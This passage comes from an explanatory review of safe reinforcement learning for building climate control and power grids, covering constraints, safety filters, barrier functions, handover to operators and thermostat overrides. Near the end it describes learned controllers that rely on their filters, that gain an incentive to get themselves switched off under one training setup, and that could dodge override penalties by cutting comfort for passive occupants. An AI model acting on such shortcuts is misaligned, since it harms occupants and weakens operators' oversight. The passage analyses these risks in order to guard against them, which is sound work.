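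Pessimism does not correct a poor objective, though. In a test of the mixed-use building with weather from Lamia in Greece, the team's ordinary controllers earned more reward than the rule-based controller, but temperature violations rose from 35% to 46% and power use also rose. Pessimistic learners trained on data from such controllers performed about the same. The team improved on the rule-based controller in both measures only when it let the policy see a sequence of past measurements as well as the latest ones. Violations then fell to 28%, and power use was 12% lower than with the rule-based controller.

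### Do limits remove the guesswork?

The best argument for limits is that people can understand them. A facility manager probably has an opinion on whether 20 K h in a fortnight is acceptable, but is unlikely to have one on whether the weight w should be 0.4 or 2. An auditor can also check a limit against the temperature log, but cannot tell from the log what weight the designer used, or from the weight how cold the rooms may get. Work by Shi and Jones (2026), cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, goes furthest in this direction. The user of an MPC controller sets a maximum number of Kelvin-hours, and the controller adjusts its comfort band during operation to meet it.

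A limit can also stay the same even when it becomes harder to meet. Chen and colleagues' strict MPC controller kept buildings comfortable where their tuned weights failed. That controller solves a new problem at every step, in whatever building it runs, whereas a Lagrangian learner adjusts its multiplier only during training. Afterwards it is an ordinary neural network, trained with whatever multiplier the training buildings required. If comfort takes more energy in the next building, the policy may break the limit as easily as a weighted one would, because the multiplier no longer adjusts. This advantage of limits therefore belongs mainly to MPC, or to learners retrained on site.

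The designer still has to choose the cap on the multiplier, the discount on future violations, and d. In the Brussels house, the cap alone determined the multiplier's final value. The designer also has to decide which violations to count together under one limit. A single limit on total discomfort across eight rooms lets the controller concentrate all the permitted discomfort in one room. The formulation that Marchesini and colleagues give for grids allows a separate limit and multiplier for each requirement, which would prevent this, but the designer would then have to set eight limits.

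The grid study by Zhang, Shen and colleagues shows how weights can return inside a constraint. They found strict limits too hard to learn from, because an action that breaks one gives the policy no hint of how to improve. They replaced the limits with a single cost,

c = 0.9 × share of buses with bad voltage + 0.1 × share of lines overloaded,

and constrained the expected total. On their largest network, with 186 lines, one overloaded line adds about 0.0005 to this cost, whether it is at 101% or 200% of its capacity. For testing, the paper defines a safety score with the weights the other way round, 0.9 for overloads and 0.1 for voltage. One of the two may be a misprint. If not, the policy trained mostly to protect voltages and the team graded it mostly on overloads.

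The paper describes the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, but as published, the constraint has no effect. The network that predicts the total cost can only give values between 0 and 1, and the paper sets the limit at 1, so the predicted cost can never exceed the limit and the penalty for exceeding it is always zero. The team reports fewer overloads and voltage violations and longer survival than with ordinary SAC. If the code matches the paper, that improvement must come from elsewhere in the method, perhaps from the large language model that suggested better actions for badly scored steps during training.

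Another approach lets an operator choose the trade-off after training. Lautenbacher and Rajaei (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a set of policies that strike different balances between line loading, distance from the original grid layout and how often the policy switches equipment. The policies were 30% more successful than a common single-objective policy at preventing grid failure when lines dropped out. Comparing how the policies behave and picking one is easier than choosing a weight or a limit in advance, although a plant with ten requirements would need a very large set of policies.

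None of these methods protects a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a strict limit on one quantity can increase the incentive to sacrifice another. Suppose an office controller's reward and limits both leave out fresh air. Closing the outdoor air damper in January then saves energy and helps the controller meet the temperature limit. The higher the multiplier on temperature, the more the controller gains by closing the damper. With a low weight on comfort, the same controller might have left the office cold but better ventilated.

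Including a quantity in the reward does not guarantee that the policy will limit it either. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) added a penalty for compressor wear to the reward for a heat pump. SAC learned to run the compressor continuously at varying power. PPO, with the same penalty, learned to alternate between off and full power, and cycled the compressor more than the baseline did. Since the extra starts reduced its reward, this looks like a failure to learn rather than a shortcut, but it still wears out the compressor. A limit on starts per day would at least have given the owner a number to compare with the plant's log.

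## Can a separate check stop unsafe actions?

Constrained training shapes a policy before deployment but does not check its actions afterwards. An action filter checks the proposed action at every control step. It predicts the action's result and passes the action on if the result stays within the limits. Otherwise it substitutes either the nearest action that keeps the result within the limits or the action of a fallback, such as the rule-based controller. The program that discarded candidate actions in the chiller-plant trials was such a filter.

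The main advantage of a separate safety filter is that its protection does not depend on how well the policy has learned, but that protection is limited by the quality of the filter.

### Rules that need no prediction

The simplest filters are fixed rules, such as the 17 °C floor in the Indiana house. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, describe one for fresh air. Their PPO policy sets the airflow in a simulated building with up to 150 people, and its reward depends only on temperature. At each step the program calculates the fresh air needed to hold carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million:

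fresh air = G × N / (limit − outdoor level),

where N is the number of people and G is the carbon dioxide each one breathes out, 0.01 litres per second. With 150 people and 400 parts per million outdoors, the answer is 2.5 cubic metres per second. The fan delivers this amount or the policy's request, whichever is larger, so the policy cannot save energy by stopping the fan.

The rule takes the number of people from a schedule. If 200 people turn up when 150 are scheduled, carbon dioxide levels off at about 1,200 parts per million even though the program follows the rule exactly. A carbon dioxide sensor would detect the extra people, but then the protection would depend on the sensor.

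A controller also tends to run close to whatever limit it is given. A version with a fixed share of outdoor air stayed below 910 parts per million, while the version with the rule stayed near the limit of 1,000 and used about 6% less cooling energy. Designers should therefore set such a limit at a level they would accept all day. The energy figures are weak evidence, because in the code printed in the paper the room temperature moves toward its setpoint whatever the policy does.

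### A heated room and a wrong model

Most filters have to predict. The review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues gives the simplest useful model of a room, which without sunshine and other heat gains is

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q.

Here C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, R is the walls' resistance to heat flow, and Q is the heating power.

Take an invented room with C = 2 kWh per degree and a lower limit of 20 °C. According to the filter's model, the room loses 0.16 kW for each degree between indoors and outdoors. It is 21 °C inside and 1 °C outside, and the policy proposes no heating for the next half-hour. The filter predicts

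21 − 0.5 × (0.16 × 20) / 2 = 20.2 °C

and lets the action through. But someone has left a window ajar, and the room really loses 0.24 kW per degree. It falls to 19.8 °C. With the right model, the filter would have rejected the proposal and substituted the nearest safe action, 0.8 kW of heating, which ends the half-hour at exactly 20 °C.

If the policy keeps outputting zero heat, the faulty filter adds some at every later step, but always too little, and the room settles at about 19.6 °C. The error does not build up, because the filter starts each prediction from the measured temperature, but the room stays below its lower limit for as long as the window is open.

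A safety margin helps. If the filter requires a prediction of at least 20.4 °C, the room ends the half-hour at 20 °C. But when it is −9 °C outside, the same margin lets the room fall to 19.8 °C, because the model's error grows with the cold. The margin therefore has to be large enough for the coldest weather, which wastes energy on mild days.

A learned policy may make such an error worse. If it earns reward for saving energy and trains with the faulty filter in place, it can learn when the filter is too lenient. None of the studies described here tests for this.

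### The nearest safe action

Finding the nearest safe action is called projection. The filter solves

minimize ‖a − a_proposed‖² over all actions a that meet the limits.

*An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) combined projection with a fallback policy for sites that manage several forms of energy together. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on real equipment. The researchers built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with a battery, solar panels and a simulated car charger, and let an RL controller learn on one while the filter checked its actions.

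The RL controller exceeded the limit on the grid connection by 594 Wh in total, compared with 27 Wh for a controller based on a decision tree. An excess of 594 Wh is small, about what the car charger uses in five minutes at full power, but the filter was supposed to enforce a hard limit and failed to do so on real equipment. The team concludes that the method makes learning on site safe if the limits are formulated accurately, but still calls it "error-prone". They found the filter useful for the other controllers too.

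*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a weakness in many filters, which predict that doubling a change will double its effect. Some also assume that only one limit matters at a time. These assumptions are reasonable for a small change in water temperature but can fail badly on a grid, where several limits may constrain an action at once.

### Control barrier functions

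A filter that looks only one step ahead may act too late. A control barrier function makes it act earlier, by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α × h.

For the room, h can be T − 20. With α = 1 per hour, the room may cool by at most one degree per hour at 21 °C, by half a degree per hour at 20.5 °C, and not at all at 20 °C. At 21 °C, with the right model, the filter therefore requires 2.8 kW of heating, compared with 0.8 kW for the half-hour check. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, describes uses in walking robots and car safety systems.

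According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a valid h when the equipment has limited power. Suppose the room's heater delivers at most 8 kW and it is −15 °C outside. At 20 °C the room loses 8.4 kW, so it cools even with the heater at full power, and T − 20 is not a valid barrier. Heating the room earlier would delay the drop below 20 °C. If the room starts at 22 °C with the heater at full power, it stays above 20 °C for about six and a half hours, which may be enough for a cold night. A filter needs the weather forecast to start heating early enough.

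Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, ran into the same limitation on a simulated grid. A grid's frequency drops when demand suddenly exceeds generation. The researchers put filters on inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, to keep the frequency within 0.07 Hz of the normal 60 Hz. When they added 525 MW of demand at three places, the frequency fell below this range at several inverters without the filters, but stayed within it with them. Their controllers involve no learning, but the filter would work the same way behind a learned policy.

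They then capped the power the inverters could deliver. Two inverters hit the cap, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. The filter had calculated the right correction, but the inverters could not deliver the power it required.

In the same study, the filters kept the frequency within limits as long as they reacted within about 12 milliseconds. With slower filters, violations appeared sooner in a detailed simulation than in the team's simpler design model. A designer who had tested only in the simpler model would have thought a slower filter was safe.

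### A learned planner with a simulation check

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, by Gitesh Malik, tests a filter on RTE's simulator, Grid2Op. A policy trained with PPO on a 14-substation network proposes either to do nothing or to disconnect one line. The filter simulates the next step and, if any line would exceed 98% of its limit, rejects the proposal and does nothing. A second version adds a learned planner that chooses broader goals for the layout of the grid.

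Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. The loadings are averages of the highest value in each run.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Highest loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced line outage | Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | – |
| | Learned policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Planner with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Learned policy alone | 200 | 88% | – |
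| | Check alone | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Planner alone | 200 | 98% | – |
| | Planner with check | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the check tripled the survival of the plain policy, which is the study's best evidence that a filter can help a weak controller. But the check did not keep the lines within their limits. One likely reason is that a line may be overloaded after an outage whatever the controller does, and when the filter blocks an action, it substitutes doing nothing, which does not have to pass the check.

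The check made only one rejection in 800 steps, so the planner's success is probably due mostly to the planner itself. Malik does not report how the planner performed without the check after an outage, which would have settled the question. On the large grid, every version survived to the end, including the learned policy with no check.

The meaning of "check alone" is also unclear, because Malik defines it in one place as random or hand-written actions with the check applied, and in another as the learned policy with the check applied. Only one test, on the small grid without outages, clearly uses random actions. In that test, random actions with the check lasted 102 steps, the learned policy alone lasted 164, and the learned policy with the check lasted 188. Avoiding bad actions was therefore not enough to run the grid well, at least when the remaining actions were chosen at random.

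The comparison doesn't include a controller that always does nothing. The only alternative to doing nothing is to disconnect a line, so a planner that rarely triggers the check may have just learned to leave the grid alone. The paper is also unfinished in places. It lists 118 buses but only 59 lines for the large grid, too few to connect them, and still contains a note to replace two of the figures.

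### A certificate for the Moroccan houses

Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove, after training, that their PPO policy would never let any of the eight houses leave the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C. With such a proof, the policy would not need a filter to check each action.

The argument starts from a record of simulated states and the room temperatures that followed ten minutes later. If a new state is close to a recorded one, the temperatures that follow should also be close. How close depends on Lipschitz constants, which cap how strongly an output reacts to an input. With a constant of 2, changing the input by 1 changes the output by at most 2. The theorem combines them into a buffer,

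r = L_z ε_z + L_o ε_o + L_u L_π ε_x + L_w ε_w.

Each ε is the largest distance from any possible state to the nearest recorded one, measured in room temperatures (z), other measurements (o), the whole state (x) and disturbances (w). The constants L_z, L_o, L_u and L_w give the effect of room temperatures, other measurements, setpoints and disturbances on the next temperatures. L_π gives the policy's own reaction to a change in the state. With the team's values,

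r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997 °C.

The theorem guarantees that the houses stay within the comfort band if all of the following hold:

- The constants are valid for every state, action and disturbance that can occur.
- The record comes within the stated distances of every possible state.
- The buffer r is smaller than 3 °C, half the width of the comfort band.
- Every recorded next temperature lies between 20 + r and 26 − r, here about 21.0 and 25.0 °C.

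The claimed safety margin of 2.003 °C is the difference between r, which is 0.997 °C, and the 3 °C it must stay below. It does not mean that the rooms stay two degrees away from their temperature limits.

### Two policies and an unreported check

The certificate applies to the second PPO policy, which the team retrained almost entirely for comfort. It cannot apply to the first, which left the comfort band in 15.4% of steps, because that policy's recorded temperatures cannot all have been between 21 and 25 °C. The paper's abstract mentions the reduction in violations and the certificate without this distinction, so a reader can easily attribute both to one controller.

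In that case there is no contradiction, but the certificate is also less useful to an owner. The team does not report how much energy the retrained policy uses, so readers can't tell whether the certified controller saves any.

The published evidence does not fully establish the certificate for the retrained policy either. The theorem requires recorded temperatures to stay between 21.0 and 25.0 °C. As evidence, the team gives a chart of the year and states that all rooms stay between 20 and 26 °C. A single recorded temperature of 20.5 °C would be consistent with that statement but would invalidate the proof. The published procedure includes the stricter test, so the team may well have run it, but they do not report the result.

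### Constants from a sample

The team calculated a true upper bound on the policy's constant, L_π, from the network's weights. They estimated the other constants from the record by comparing pairs of similar states and taking the largest ratio of output change to input change.

The largest ratio in a sample can be much smaller than the true maximum. Suppose that raising a cooling setpoint by one degree usually warms a room by 0.1 degrees in ten minutes, but by 0.8 degrees when the change switches the cooling unit off. If no recorded pair straddles the switching point, the estimate is 0.1. The steepest reactions may occur in weather that the record barely covers, when a guarantee matters most.

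Estimates can also be too high, because two recorded states usually differ in several ways at once, and the calculation may attribute the whole difference in outcome to one of them. The team's estimate of L_z is 34.6. Taken literally, this means that a room that is one degree warmer now could be 34.6 degrees warmer ten minutes later. In the invented room above, it would be 0.98 degrees warmer. The team's estimate looks far too high, which makes the certificate more cautious, but the other constants could still be too low.

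If the four estimated constants were all twice as large, the buffer would be about 2 °C. This is still below 3 °C, but the recorded temperatures would have to stay between 22 and 24 °C all year. The certificate can therefore tolerate less error than the margin of 2.003 °C suggests.

The distances have a similar problem. The team measured how far each recorded state is from its nearest neighbor in the record and took the largest value, which misses gaps. If a record contains every hundredth of a degree from 21 to 22 °C and from 24 to 25 °C, each value has a neighbor 0.01 degrees away, but 23 °C is one degree from the nearest recorded value.

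By a rough count that is not the team's, covering room temperatures from 20 to 26 °C at their distance of 0.0107 °C takes about 280 values for one room, more than 78,000 combinations for two rooms and about 4 × 10¹⁹ for eight. A simulated year has only 52,560 steps, so it must leave large gaps. At best, the certificate applies near the conditions of that year. Ziadi and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the certificate's validity depends on the estimates and on the operating conditions they cover.

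### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to act safely by itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) attribute this to projection, which turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. In the heated room, with the right model, the filter changes requests for 0, 0.3 and 0.7 kW to 0.8 kW. All three earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer the policy towards the request closest to safety.

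*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) measured the effect of removing part of the filter. The controller had to keep enough battery charge to run a local grid cut off from the main one. With the complete filter, the largest shortfall was practically zero. Without the part that protected this reserve, the same policy had a shortfall of 0.40, compared with 0.67 for a policy trained without the filter. Training with the filter had reduced the shortfall, but the policy still needed the filter to maintain the reserve.

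One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four tasks, including holding a room near its setpoint at low electricity cost. With one of their two algorithms, the penalty helped slightly on that task and a good deal on two others. But a large penalty could make performance much worse on one task, so the designer again has to choose a weight.

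*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on a filter does no harm as long as the filter stays in place. The paper assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. It proves that a policy trained and run behind such a filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. This also answers the common objection that filters necessarily reduce performance.

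In experiments with a simulated robot car, one filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency maneuver, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. No violations occurred during training with this filter. Another filter used a neural network to estimate which actions were safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than in training without a filter.

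The proof is sound, but its assumption is hard to meet in a building or on a grid, because neither can be made safe by stopping it, as a car can. Turning off a house's heating in January is unsafe, and shutting down a grid causes a blackout. In a building, the nearest equivalent to stopping a car is switching to a conventional controller that reliably keeps within the limits from any state the filter allows.

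Relying on the filter becomes dangerous when the filter fails or someone switches it off. The number of corrections gives some warning. After the line outages in Malik's tests, the filter rejected about one in seven of the plain policy's actions, so the policy clearly needed the filter. Plant operators who log this rate can also notice when it starts to rise.

### Unmeasured limits and no safe option

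A filter can block only the violations it checks for. Malik's filter calculates line loadings one step ahead but not the effects of the next failure, so it can allow an action that breaks N-1 security. Engineers could add an N-1 check of every proposed action, but this would require many more calculations. As with limits in training, someone has to think of a requirement before the filter can enforce it.

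Sometimes no available action respects every limit. *FAITH* (2026), a study of filters for complex systems, points out that projection then gives no answer, because it looks for the nearest safe action and does not rank the unsafe ones by harm. A designer can rank the limits in advance, so that the filter lets a room get slightly too warm rather than let its air become stale. The filter can also hand control to a fallback, as happened in the chiller plants when their limits conflicted. Doing nothing is the easiest fallback to program, but an overloaded grid line may then trip a few minutes later.

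## How do operators take control back, and does it work?

When a filter finds no safe action, another controller, usually the conventional one, has to run the plant. Operators can also make that switch themselves. Several teams have published their rules for the handover, but they rarely report how often anyone used them or what happened next.

### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced software that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators, who made the changes by hand. The operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the software could save as much energy without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*,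 describe the system that followed, which sent new settings straight to the equipment every five minutes.

The AI control system had eight safety mechanisms. The software discarded actions it had low confidence in. The cloud software and the local control system each checked the remaining action against their own list of limits. The system monitored the plant continuously for violations, and the cloud and the plant communicated constantly. After a violation, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevented sudden changes. The site's ordinary rules served as a backup. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the software's.

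The double check protects against a fault in the cloud software. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They do not report how often the plant switched to its neutral state or operators stepped in, so their account describes the design without testing it.

### The switch in the chiller-plant trials

In the trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, the rule-based controller ran each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch.

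The learned controller was automatically removed from control if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. It was also removed if a software bug or conflicting limits kept it from producing an action. The developers and Trane could each switch it off if its recommendations made them uneasy, but only Trane could switch it back on.

This makes the controller easy to remove and harder to bring back, which gives people a chance to find out what went wrong. The drop-outs also helped reveal problems, since Luo and colleagues noticed some faults in the plant's data only by watching the controller closely or by seeing that it had lost control. This is modest evidence that automatic drop-out works, but the plant loses its energy savings until a person acts.

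Ali and colleagues automate both giving the policy control of their hotel cooling valves and taking it back. Each unit starts in shadow mode, in which the system records the policy's recommendations without carrying them out. The policy may take control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it. It loses control when the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a unit from switching back and forth, but 60% is lenient, because a policy could be in violation half the time and stay in control. The thresholds have not yet been tested on a real failure, because the policy has run only in shadow mode.

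### Switching without a jolt

A safe handover begins with detecting the problem. Software can easily detect a broken limit or a missing action. A lost connection is more dangerous because equipment keeps following its last setpoint. If the link to the cloud fails at 2 a.m., a setpoint that suited the night can stay in force through a hot afternoon unless a local timer cancels it. Detection also fails if the sensor used to check a limit is faulty.

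The plant then needs a neutral state. In a building this is usually the conventional controller, which is not always safer. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an MPC controller that ran two floors of a California office for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. Three cooling compressors failed before the spring 2025 tests, and the conventional controller let some zones overheat. After the team entered the lost cooling capacity into the MPC controller, it circulated cool outdoor air all night and reduced the next day's discomfort, although it overcooled some zones. Returning the building to the conventional controller would probably have made it hotter.

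A power grid has no comparable neutral state. Freezing the layout leaves an overload in place, and restoring the original layout can take several switching actions, each of which redirects power.

The third step is to avoid a sudden jump. Suppose a conventional loop sets a cooling valve to

u = K × e + I,

where e is how many degrees too warm the room is, K is a fixed multiplier and I is a running total of past errors. The learned controller has left the valve 20% open, the room is 2 °C too warm, and K is 10 percentage points per degree. If the idle loop still holds I = 40 from the day before, the valve jumps to 60% at the handover. Setting I to 20 − 10 × 2 = 0 at that moment makes the valve start at 20% and open gradually as I grows. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

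The learned controller can cause the same kind of jump when it resumes control. Ali and colleagues prevent this by keeping each command within 10 percentage points of the last one the equipment carried out, regardless of its source. If the conventional controller left the valve at 80% and the learned controller's target is 20%, the change takes at least six cycles, or half an hour. If the limit applied to the learned controller's own last proposal instead, its proposals could fall to 20% in shadow mode, and the valve would then move 60 points at once when the learned controller took over.

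A gradual transfer is a poor choice when the room is already dangerously hot, so designers could let cooling increase quickly but decrease slowly.

Last, someone has to decide when the learned controller may resume control. Trane's manual switch suits a fault with an unknown cause, while an automatic return is easier to justify after a brief loss of connection.

### How much time is there?

Operators have much less time to take control back in a server room than in an office. In a hypothetical room with 100 kW of servers and 500 cubic metres of air, the servers produce enough heat to warm the air by 10 °C in about a minute if all cooling stops. If only a tenth of the cooling is lost, the same warming takes about ten minutes, so a controller that acts every five minutes has one or two chances to correct its mistake. A real room warms more slowly because racks, walls and floors absorb some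 of the heat.

| System | Time before harm | Who or what can take over |
|---|---|---|
| House or office | Usually hours | Staff or occupants, if they notice |
| Server room without cooling | Minutes | An automatic fallback, with staff as a backup |
| Overloaded line in Grid2Op | 15 minutes, or none above 150% | An operator with a plan ready, or automatic protection |
| Grid frequency after a sudden rise in demand | Milliseconds to seconds | Automatic control only |

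Even 15 minutes can be too short for people with other work to do. *Operator-in-the-Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Evaluation* (Myer, 2025) tested advisory software in a federal office building in Newark, New Jersey. The software sent staff alerts when they should reduce the building's electricity use, and they had 15 minutes to respond. They could not respond in time to any of the 29 alerts, and after about 90 days they had the alerts turned off. They also stopped separate air-quality alerts, some of which had arrived in the middle of the night.

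The same staff managed 14 demand-response events over two summers, which cut demand by 76 kW (20%) on average. They received notice the day before each event and again that morning. In a focus group of five, they preferred making the changes themselves to automatic control. Google's operators preferred automatic control, but software that updates its advice every five minutes can produce 288 recommendations a day. Although the Newark software was not a learned controller, an urgent request to take over from one would reach building staff in much the same way.

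Control rooms have staff on duty around the clock, and their tools can give operators time to decide. GridOptions, for instance, offers them several plans to choose from, hours in advance.

### When building staff step in

Good figures on how often building staff override automation are hard to find. The closest figure comes from a promotional page, Johnson Controls' *Smarter chilled water plant drives measurable energy savings at federal site*. The company's optimizer ran a six-chiller plant in automatic mode for only 42% of the year. It saved 4.5% of the plant's energy, and the company expects 12% with continuous automatic operation. If savings were proportional to running time, 42% of the year would yield about 5%, so the time out of automatic mode would explain most of the shortfall. But the company does not say why the optimizer was out of automatic mode for the other 58% of the year.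 Staff may have distrusted it, or the plant may have needed maintenance.

An override can also cause trouble if the controller doesn't account for it. During a wildfire near the California office, the operators closed the outdoor air dampers to keep out the smoke. The MPC controller malfunctioned because its model still treated outdoor air as available. Zanetti and colleagues then added a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum and the maximum outdoor air to zero. The operators were right to step in, but the controller needed information about which of its actions no longer worked, as an RL policy would.

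People can also supervise a controller less as they grow confident in it. Zanetti and colleagues watched theirs closely in early tests and less in later ones. In the summer of 2025, they left it unattended for most of the test. It kept the building comfortable and drew no complaints, but its objective gave temperature slightly less weight than before, and nobody had retuned it for the new electricity prices. Nothing went wrong, but a badly chosen weight could go unnoticed with so little supervision.

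### When occupants override a thermostat

Override rates are better known for homes. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event turned down the air conditioning for three hours from about 3 p.m., and occupants overrode the change 12.9% of the time. The rate varied with the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, occupants' experience of earlier events and how often they normally adjusted the thermostat. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, based on about 5,000 US households, also identifies weather, housing type and past overrides as important.

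In data from 1,400 single-person homes, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* reports that occupants took a median of 15 minutes to respond to a setpoint change of 8 °F (4.4 °C) and 30 minutes to respond to a change of 2 °F (1.1 °C).

An override usually works for the occupant, because the cooling comes back on, but the grid loses part of the expected reduction in demand. Estimates of this loss vary widely. In the study of 6,389 thermostats, the share of the reduction lost was of the same order as the override rate. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* modelled 403 thermostats in a Southern California scheme. About 15% of participants left each event, which lowered the scheme's contribution to grid reliability from 34% to 25%. Another summary of this research, *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior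 on a Summer Demand Response Program*, reports that overrides halved the savings in cooling load.

Losing half the savings to 15% of the participants seems surprising. Suppose 100 homes save 1 kW each. If 15 of them return to normal use, the other 85 still save 85 kW. The total would fall to 50 kW only if each of the 15 used about 2.3 kW more than normal. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) explains that an air conditioner works harder after an override while it brings the house back to its old temperature. But a central unit draws only about 3 kW, so this rebound probably accounts for only part of the loss.

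Liddell and colleagues evaluated a scheme in Sacramento, California, in which customers can always override it. In the four-hour events of 2024, homes that all started at the same time saved an average of 1.32 kW each in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. Savings declined partly because of overrides and partly because houses warmed up to their new setpoints, which restarted the air conditioning. The team does not separate the two effects.

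The override rate is a poor measure of discomfort. People who are asleep, out or unsure how the thermostat works may not override it, however hot the house gets. Others change the setting because they are leaving for work.

### Grid operators and automated advice

No published study seems to have measured how often grid operators accept bad advice from a learned controller. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes AI-based advice in control rooms as still at a very early stage, so few operators have worked with it for long.

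Research on other kinds of work gives reasons for concern. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a general review of how people work with AI, describes how people who do not understand a system well may reject good advice or accept bad advice without checking it. They may also lose skills they no longer practise. The review cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, which used a model and found that people working with AI can lose knowledge that the AI lacks.

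On a grid, such knowledge might include a switch that sometimes sticks or a line that is due for repair. A human check is useful in large part because operators know these things. Operators would also get less practice. If an operator used to handle 200 congestion problems a year and software now solves 99% of them, the operator handles two, probably the hardest.

GridOptions requires operators to choose among several plans, which may keep them more involved than approving a single recommendation would. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* also recommends introducing such tools gradually, so that operators have time to learn and build trust. Both ideas are sensible, but whether operators catch mistakes still has to be measured.

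### What a controller learns from an override

Overrides also enter the data a controller learns from and can mislead it. Suppose a policy closes a cooling valve to 20%, a staff member opens it to 80%, and the room cools. If the log records 20%, the policy learns that closing the valve cools the room. Ali and colleagues avoid this by recording the command the equipment carried out.

A designer can also leave out training data recorded while another controller was in charge. Luo and colleagues trained only on data from their own controller, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much. This was reasonable because the rule-based controller's actions had hardly varied. But a controller trained this way learns nothing from how the fallback controller recovers the plant after a mistake.

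Training can give a policy an incentive to get itself switched off. Suppose energy use reduces a policy's reward by 10 points per step, and staff switch the policy off after 10 of 100 steps. If training treats the switch-off as the end of the task, the policy loses 100 points instead of 1,000, so being switched off scores better than running to the end. Ali and colleagues treat gaps in the data as interruptions rather than endings, so the policy's estimated total reward still includes the penalties that would have followed.

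A policy can also treat thermostat changes as noise, as in the simulated Madrid house, where they came at random.

Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024) simulated more realistic occupants in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*. They used thermostat records from 701 homes in Quebec to estimate how likely people are to change the setting at each indoor temperature. They then trained a separate SAC policy to run the heat pump in each of ten simulated houses. Demand-response events made up about 4% of the winter but accounted for 21% of the overrides, so an override was about six times as likely in an event hour as in any other hour.

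The policies reduced electricity use during events by 17% on average, compared with 22% when occupants could not override. Overrides also became fewer and smaller during training, so a policy can save energy while avoiding overrides. But the early policies were barely trained and heated the houses badly. The team did not simulate overrides with ordinary heating, so the policies may have reduced overrides just by learning to heat a house, without learning what each household preferred.

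The reward did not penalize overrides directly, so an override affected it only by moving the setpoint. The room could be up to 2 °C below the setpoint without penalty. This caused problems in one house, where the temperature fell below 16 °C and the occupants raised the setpoint several times, to 22 °C. The house took hours to warm up, and by then the setpoint had returned to just under 20 °C. The policy now lost reward because the house was too warm, and the heating swung up and down. Kaspar and colleagues considered penalizing each override but decided against it because it might have made these swings worse.

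*Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort* (Korkusuz, 2024) used one simulated person's thermostat changes as the reward for a PPO policy, which had to infer comfort from them. The policy kept the Predicted Mean Vote, a comfort index in which 0 is neutral, between −0.6 and 0.6. A policy that received the index directly kept it between −0.2 and 0.2. By the standard formula, about 12% of people are dissatisfied at the edges of the first range and about 6% at the edges of the second. Thermostat changes therefore carry useful information about comfort, but less than a direct measure, at least for a simulated person who reliably reacts to discomfort.

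Penalizing a policy when people override it could create a new unsafe shortcut. Instead of keeping everyone comfortable, a policy that spreads a cut in demand across many homes could avoid the penalty by giving the longest cuts to people who never touch the thermostat, including those who do not know how to use it.

No published case seems to show a learned controller doing this, but in the Sacramento scheme the utility sorted customers in a similar way by hand. For one event in 2025, it used each customer's past savings to decide how long to turn down the air conditioning. It put customers who had stopped saving energy after two hours in a two-hour group, and kept those who had saved in every hour eligible for the whole event. This is a reasonable way to get more out of each event, but the utility cannot tell from past savings who was comfortable and who put up with the heat.

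## What do regulators require before a learned controller may act alone?

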